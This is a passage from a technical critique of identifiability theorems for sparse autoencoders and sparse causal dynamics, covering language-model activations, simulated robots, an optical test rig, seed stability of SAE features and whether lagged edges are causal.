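The defence works for the decoder but conflicts with the rest of the proof. The theorem also requires the latents to have a positive density everywhere, so that every combination of values is possible. Under such a density, the probability that 3,047 of 3,072 latents are exactly zero is zero. The proof also needs a linear encoder. Applying a linear encoder to the true decoder's output gives a map of rank at most 768, but a map that reorders and rescales 3,072 latents has rank 3,072. TopK avoids this contradiction only by making the encoder nonlinear. Of the sizes Song and colleagues tried, only 768 latents can satisfy the premise, and their main examples use 3,072.

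A theorem about sparse codes might be more useful here. The cited research shows that, under certain conditions, sparse codes alone determine the dictionary. If those conditions hold, the transition does not have to identify the latents, which would favour learning the dictionary first and the graph afterwards.

The assumption of positive density is also doubtful for physical systems. Li and colleagues motivate their method with human joints as latents, but a bone keeps two neighbouring joints a fixed distance apart. Their positions therefore satisfy an equation, and most combinations of positions are impossible. Using joint angles would avoid this problem, although a knee still has a limited range.

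### Checking for sufficient variability

Sufficient variability is a condition on derivatives at the true latents, but the learned model allows a partial test of it when transitions are sparse and the noise is Gaussian. The learned Jacobians then equal $J_v^{\top} J_f J_v$, where $J_v$ is the same invertible matrix at every point. Multiplying by fixed invertible matrices preserves linear independence, so the learned Jacobians include as many linearly independent matrices as the true ones.

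Suppose a fitted model has 30 edges, but its Jacobians at thousands of points span only 12 dimensions. If the model fits perfectly and has no more edges than the true system, then the true system has at least 30 edges and its Jacobians also span only 12 dimensions. This violates the premise that the Jacobians span as many dimensions as there are edges. A linear model with more than one edge always fails this test because its Jacobian is the same at every point.

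Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. A true system with four edges may have Jacobians that span two dimensions and become diagonal after a rotation. The sparsest model then has two edges and two linearly independent Jacobians, so it passes even though the true system violates the premise. An analyst would also have to decide which small variations in the Jacobian are estimation error.

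Changes between known regimes can provide variability instead, but the number of regimes needed grows with the number of latents. LEAP's nonlinear theorem requires $2n + 1$ regimes for $n$ latents, so 3,072 latents would need 6,145. A dataset of 50 million tokens would then have about 8,100 tokens per regime. If 25 latents are active per token, an average latent would be active only about 66 times in each regime.

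### A transition that stays the same

IDOL, the masked models and the linear model all fit one transition function to the whole dataset. Evidence from *Priors in Time* suggests this is wrong for language-model activations. In two pretrained models, the correlation between activations a given number of tokens apart depends on where in the text they occur. In an artificial signal built to be stationary, meaning its statistics do not change over time, the correlations and the number of dimensions stay nearly constant.

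How much non-stationarity distorts a linear graph depends on when its latents are active. Suppose an edge has a coefficient of 0.8 in legal texts, which make up 1% of tokens, and zero elsewhere. If the source latent varies equally in all texts, a regression on the pooled data gives a coefficient of 0.008. If the source is active only in legal texts, the regression gives 0.8. Latents that are active only in one kind of text therefore protect a graph from some kinds of non-stationarity.

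The same study found that the preceding 500 activations can account for up to 80% of the variance in the current one, whereas a random 500-dimensional subspace would capture on average only 12% of a vector with 4,096 coordinates. But the calculation projects each activation onto its own context, which amounts to choosing new coefficients at every token, so it does not show that a fixed set of coefficients would predict nearly as well.

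Twenty lags may be too few. A topic introduced 300 tokens ago can influence two latents now, and a model with 20 lags would have to treat that influence as noise shared by the two latents, which violates the theorems' assumption of independent noise. In a preliminary attempt with 100 lags, Song and colleagues found additional relations, such as one from "seek" to "opportunity", but they leave a systematic study to future work.

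*Priors in Time* proves that some neighbouring activations must receive different codes if activations vary locally in at least as many dimensions as an accurate SAE has active latents. The number of dimensions grows along a text, but a TopK SAE keeps the number of active latents fixed, so it may represent the same information with different latents early and late in a document. The edges between those latents would then change too, which an analyst could check by fitting the graph separately to early and late tokens.

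### Whether real dynamics are sparse

Simulated robots allow a direct test of sparsity because the simulator can compute the true Jacobian. In *Dynamic Sparsity*, Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025) took a million steps from trained agents on each of eight standard control tasks and counted the entries of the state Jacobian that stayed below $10^{-12}$ in every sample.

| Task | State variables | Entries that are always zero | Share |
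|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4 | 3 of 16 | 18.8% |
| Swimmer | 16 | 30 of 256 | 11.7% |
| Cheetah | 18 | 17 of 324 | 5.2% |
| Walker | 18 | 17 of 324 | 5.2% |
| Cartpole, ball in cup and two finger tasks | 4 to 8 | 0 | 0% |

The counts suggest that all the permanent zeros reflect symmetries of space. A cheetah runs the same way wherever it is on the track, so its horizontal position should affect only its own next value, which gives 17 zeros among 18 variables. A swimmer has two such coordinates, which gives 2 × 15 = 30 zeros, and the direction of the reacher's first joint would account for the other three. If this explanation is right, the remaining variables all influence one another.

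Mechanism sparsity would then guarantee very little. The cheetah's 17 variables other than horizontal position all have the same parents and the same children, so the theory guarantees only that horizontal position is separated from them, and they may stay mixed with one another. Recording the agent's actions would not help, because no action Jacobian in the eight tasks has an entry that is always zero.

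These results also weaken the argument that a skeleton has sparse dynamics because each joint connects to few others. The cheetah and the walker have such skeletons, but a force on one limb accelerates the others within one time step through the rigid links between them.

Allowing instantaneous edges partly addresses this problem. The simulator's Jacobian measures total influence across a step, which can be dense even if the underlying graph is sparse. Suppose the first of 18 latents depends on all 18 previous values, and each later latent depends on its own past and on the present value of the latent before it. This graph has 18 + 17 + 17 = 52 edges, but all 324 entries of the total derivative can be non-zero. IDOL could represent such a system sparsely, while a mask on delayed inputs could not, but nobody has shown that the robots have a graph of this form.

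The evidence is better for sparsity that depends on the state. Pandaram and colleagues found more zeros when a robot finger was not touching the object it spins, and when the string between a ball and a cup was slack. The pattern usually lasted several steps. This favours state-dependent masks over a single global graph. However, the matching identifiability result of Baumgartner and colleagues covers fixed physical parameters, not latents that influence one another over time.

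The dynamics may be sparser in practice than the study suggests, because its threshold counts an influence of one part in a billion as an edge and its total includes every edge that appears even once in a million steps. A graph that ignored negligible influences might be much sparser, but the theorems do not cover approximate zeros.

For language models, no comparable ground truth exists. Song and colleagues' theorem assumes that relations between concepts are sparse, so it cannot be evidence for that assumption, although they write that their theoretical foundation "validates" it.

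### Recovery from a real optical system

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested whether existing methods can recover known variables from real measurements. Their device shines a coloured light through two rotating polarisers at a camera. The five latents are the brightness of the light's red, green and blue components and the angles of the two polarisers. The researchers set these values themselves, so they know them exactly.

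Three methods were each run five times. A contrastive method, which compares data from different interventions on the latents, had an MCC of only 0.285 on real images, but 0.891 on images from a noise-free simulator with the same inputs. The graph it learned needed 7.6 edge corrections on average for the real images and 2.0 for the simulated ones. The real images contain noise from the flickering light source and the camera, while the method assumes a noise-free decoder.

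CITRIS, a temporal method that uses information about interventions, failed on both kinds of image. Its matched latents explained about 9% of the variance in the true latents on real data and 12% on simulated data. The third method, which compares different sets of measurements, or views, of the same scene, recovered the colours but not the polariser angles, even when one of the views measured the angle almost directly.

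The images contain enough information to recover the angles, since a network with the same architecture predicted them well when trained with the correct answers. Gamella and colleagues therefore distinguish two possible causes of failure, a wrong assumption about the data and a problem in training. The contrastive method's collapse on real images suggests a wrong assumption. They could not determine the cause for the other two methods, despite large hyperparameter searches and checks that reproduced earlier synthetic experiments.

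All three methods use interventions or multiple views, not sparse dynamics, to identify the latents, so these failures are not direct evidence against Jacobian penalties, masks or sparse linear models. The experimenters also chose the distribution of the latents, so the test cannot show whether natural processes are sparse. The test is relevant to the assumption of a noise-free decoder, which IDOL also makes. In IDOL's own simulations, its MCC fell as observation noise increased.

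The device would also suit a direct comparison of the estimators. Researchers could drive the lights and polarisers with a known sparse transition, record the images, and fit IDOL, a masked model and a linear model to the same sequence. This would test them on a real decoder with a known graph. Varying the transition from linear to strongly nonlinear would then show how much each estimator depends on the right function class.

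### Finite data and the fewest edges

The theorems compare models that match the data distribution exactly. With a finite dataset, an analyst has to decide how much worse a fit to accept to remove an edge. Suppose a latent has an influence of 0.05, and both the latent and the noise have variance 1. Including the influence improves the log-likelihood by about 0.00125 per sample. With 100,000 samples the gain is 125, which is easily enough to keep the edge. With 1,000 samples the gain is only 1.25. BIC, a standard criterion, subtracts 3.45 from the log-likelihood for an extra parameter at that sample size, so an analyst using it would delete a real edge.

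False positives become common when there are many possible edges. The linear model with 3,072 latents and 20 lags has 189 million candidates. If all the true coefficients were zero and the errors were Gaussian, about 108 ordinary regression estimates would be at least five standard errors from zero by chance. An estimate that far from zero would be very strong evidence for a single edge chosen in advance.

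Training must also find the model with the fewest edges. For two latents, one could fit all 16 possible delayed graphs and compare them. For ten latents, there are $2^{100}$ graphs, or about $10^{30}$. Gradient descent searches this space with no guarantee of reaching the minimum. A lasso on fixed latents does reach the minimum of its own objective, but that objective is not the edge count.

Pandaram and colleagues tried an L1 penalty on the Jacobian of an ordinary neural network with two hidden layers of 512 units. The penalty produced more near-zero entries but worsened next-state predictions. Even networks trained to match the true Jacobian had far fewer near-zero entries than the simulator. The threshold for zero was $10^{-6}$, which a smooth network will rarely meet without a mask. Some of the missing zeros may therefore be small entries above the threshold rather than large false ones.

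A further loss that penalised only the entries that were truly zero increased sparsity without worsening predictions. The ordinary L1 penalty therefore seems to worsen predictions by shrinking real influences, which is hard to avoid when the analyst does not know the graph.

### Agreement across seeds

Training the model repeatedly tests the guarantees without ground truth. If a theorem's premises hold and training finds the best model, every run should find the same latents. If the runs disagree, at least one of those conditions has failed.

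SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds often learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that only 30% of features were shared across seeds for an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity.

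Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured this for individual features in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same activations from one layer of GPT-2, in the same order, so only the initial weights differed. They count a feature as reappearing in another SAE if any of that SAE's decoder columns has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the feature's own decoder column. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%.

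| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

With more training data, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens, 200 times as many as Song and colleagues used. Unstable features matter less than stable ones for reconstruction and for predicting the next token, and they tend to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words.

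An edge is reproducible only if the features at both ends are. If features were paired at random, both would be stable in 27% of pairs in the main TopK setting, and in 9% with the 30% overlap in Llama. Strong edges may be reproducible more often, because stable features are active more than twice as often as unstable ones and so provide more data. Song and colleagues ran experiments with two other seeds but do not report how many features or edges agreed.

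The features that differ between runs still span nearly the same subspace, which matters for sparse dynamics. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 80 ordinary features and 20 that all lay in one plane. The SAEs recovered the ordinary features almost every time and found the plane, but the features in it reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

This resembles the rotation problem in the two-variable examples, where the data determine a plane but not the axes within it. A sparse transition might determine the axes and make these features reproducible. Training a joint model and an ordinary SAE with ten seeds each would test this, and is perhaps the easiest way to find out whether the identifiability theory helps on real activations.

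Agreement between runs would not prove that the features are right. In the earlier linear example with an instantaneous edge, the model with the wrong variable was sparser, so every run could agree on it. Still, checking stability across runs reveals some failures that other measures miss. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable features fell sharply, while automatic interpretability scores could remain high.

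### What an edge between tokens means

Even with the right latents, a lagged edge in a language model need not describe a cause. A transformer computes a layer's activation at one token from the layer below, using attention to read earlier tokens. It does not use the same layer's activation at the previous token:

```
  layer 8     a(t-1)           a(t)
                ^            ^   ^
                |          /     |
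                |        /       |
  layer 7     b(t-1) ---'      b(t)
```

The two activations in layer 8 share a cause in layer 7, and neither affects the other. Suppose a layer-7 feature $u$ has variance 1, the earlier layer-8 latent is $u$ plus independent variation with variance 0.25, and the later one is $0.8u$ plus other influences. Regressing the later latent on the earlier one gives a coefficient of 0.8/1.25 = 0.64, but setting the earlier latent to a different value would not change the later one.

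This applies to every lagged edge that Song and colleagues fit, because they use activations from one layer while the model reads existing text. Intervening on an earlier activation cannot change a later one in the same layer. The text is another common cause, because the "affirmed" latent may respond to that word regardless of what came before it. Song and colleagues note that strongly related features tend to be active in very similar prompts, which is what a common cause would produce.

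A causal path does exist when the model generates its own text, because changing an activation can change the next word, which then becomes part of the model's input. To test whether the edge is causal, an experimenter could strengthen the "appeals" latent during generation and measure the "affirmed" latent over the next 20 tokens. If the edge is causal, the "affirmed" latent should rise by roughly the amount the fitted matrices predict, and by more than it does after an equally large change to an unrelated latent. The effect within that layer should disappear if the experimenter forces the model to output the same words as before.

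Testing a claim about how the model processes text would need a different intervention. The experimenter could remove the suspected feature from a lower layer at the earlier token and check whether the later latent changes. Blocking attention from the later token to the earlier one should then prevent the change. Replacing only the word "appeals" in the opinion would separate the word's influence from the genre's.

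Song and colleagues support the edges with examples and the relation score, but report no intervention on an edge. Their experiments with steering vectors, which represent the change in activation between words such as "king" and "queen", test whether the model finds consistent features. The average correlation between these changes within a category exceeded 0.86, which is evidence about the latents rather than the edges.

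A graph may be useful even if it does not describe a mechanism. Paulo and Belrose similarly regard SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activations, not a list of the features a model truly uses. Researchers could use a predictive graph to summarise regularities in a large set of activations, flag texts in which an expected feature fails to appear, or choose which interventions to try. *Priors in Time* shows that prediction can be useful without any graph. Its method splits each activation into a part predictable from context and a new part, and the predictable part tracks events in stories and the structure of ambiguous sentences.

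The reply is sound, but it changes what counts as evidence. A predictive graph should forecast latents in new text better than simple alternatives, including one that uses only counts of which words follow which. If word counts also link "appeals" to "affirmed", the graph has to provide information beyond those counts. Predicting well also doesn't justify using the graph to control a model. Song and colleagues suggest that future work could use their causal structures for targeted alignment interventions, but such interventions require the edges to be causal.

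### Jacobian sparse autoencoders without a theorem

JSAEs have no identifiability theorem, but they need fewer assumptions about data. Their edges are derivatives of an MLP that the researcher can run and change, so a common cause cannot create an edge. The MLP is also the same function at every token, however much the activations change along a text.

The case for JSAEs instead rests on experiments. JSAEs reconstruct activations about as well as ordinary SAEs and have fewer large derivatives, and when one input latent changes, the changes in output mostly match those derivatives. These results support the claim that an edge describes the layer's computation between two given latents, but they do not show that those latents are the only reasonable ones. JSAEs use TopK on both sides, the activation rule with the highest seed dependence in the comparison above, and two pairs of SAEs could describe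 the same MLP with different graphs.

The Jacobian penalty might reduce this ambiguity by favouring particular axes, or increase it by adding more local optima. Training several JSAE pairs with different seeds and comparing the derivatives between matched features would help distinguish these possibilities. If the same strong edges appeared across seeds, that would be empirical evidence that JSAEs learn them reliably, which the theorems cannot currently guarantee.
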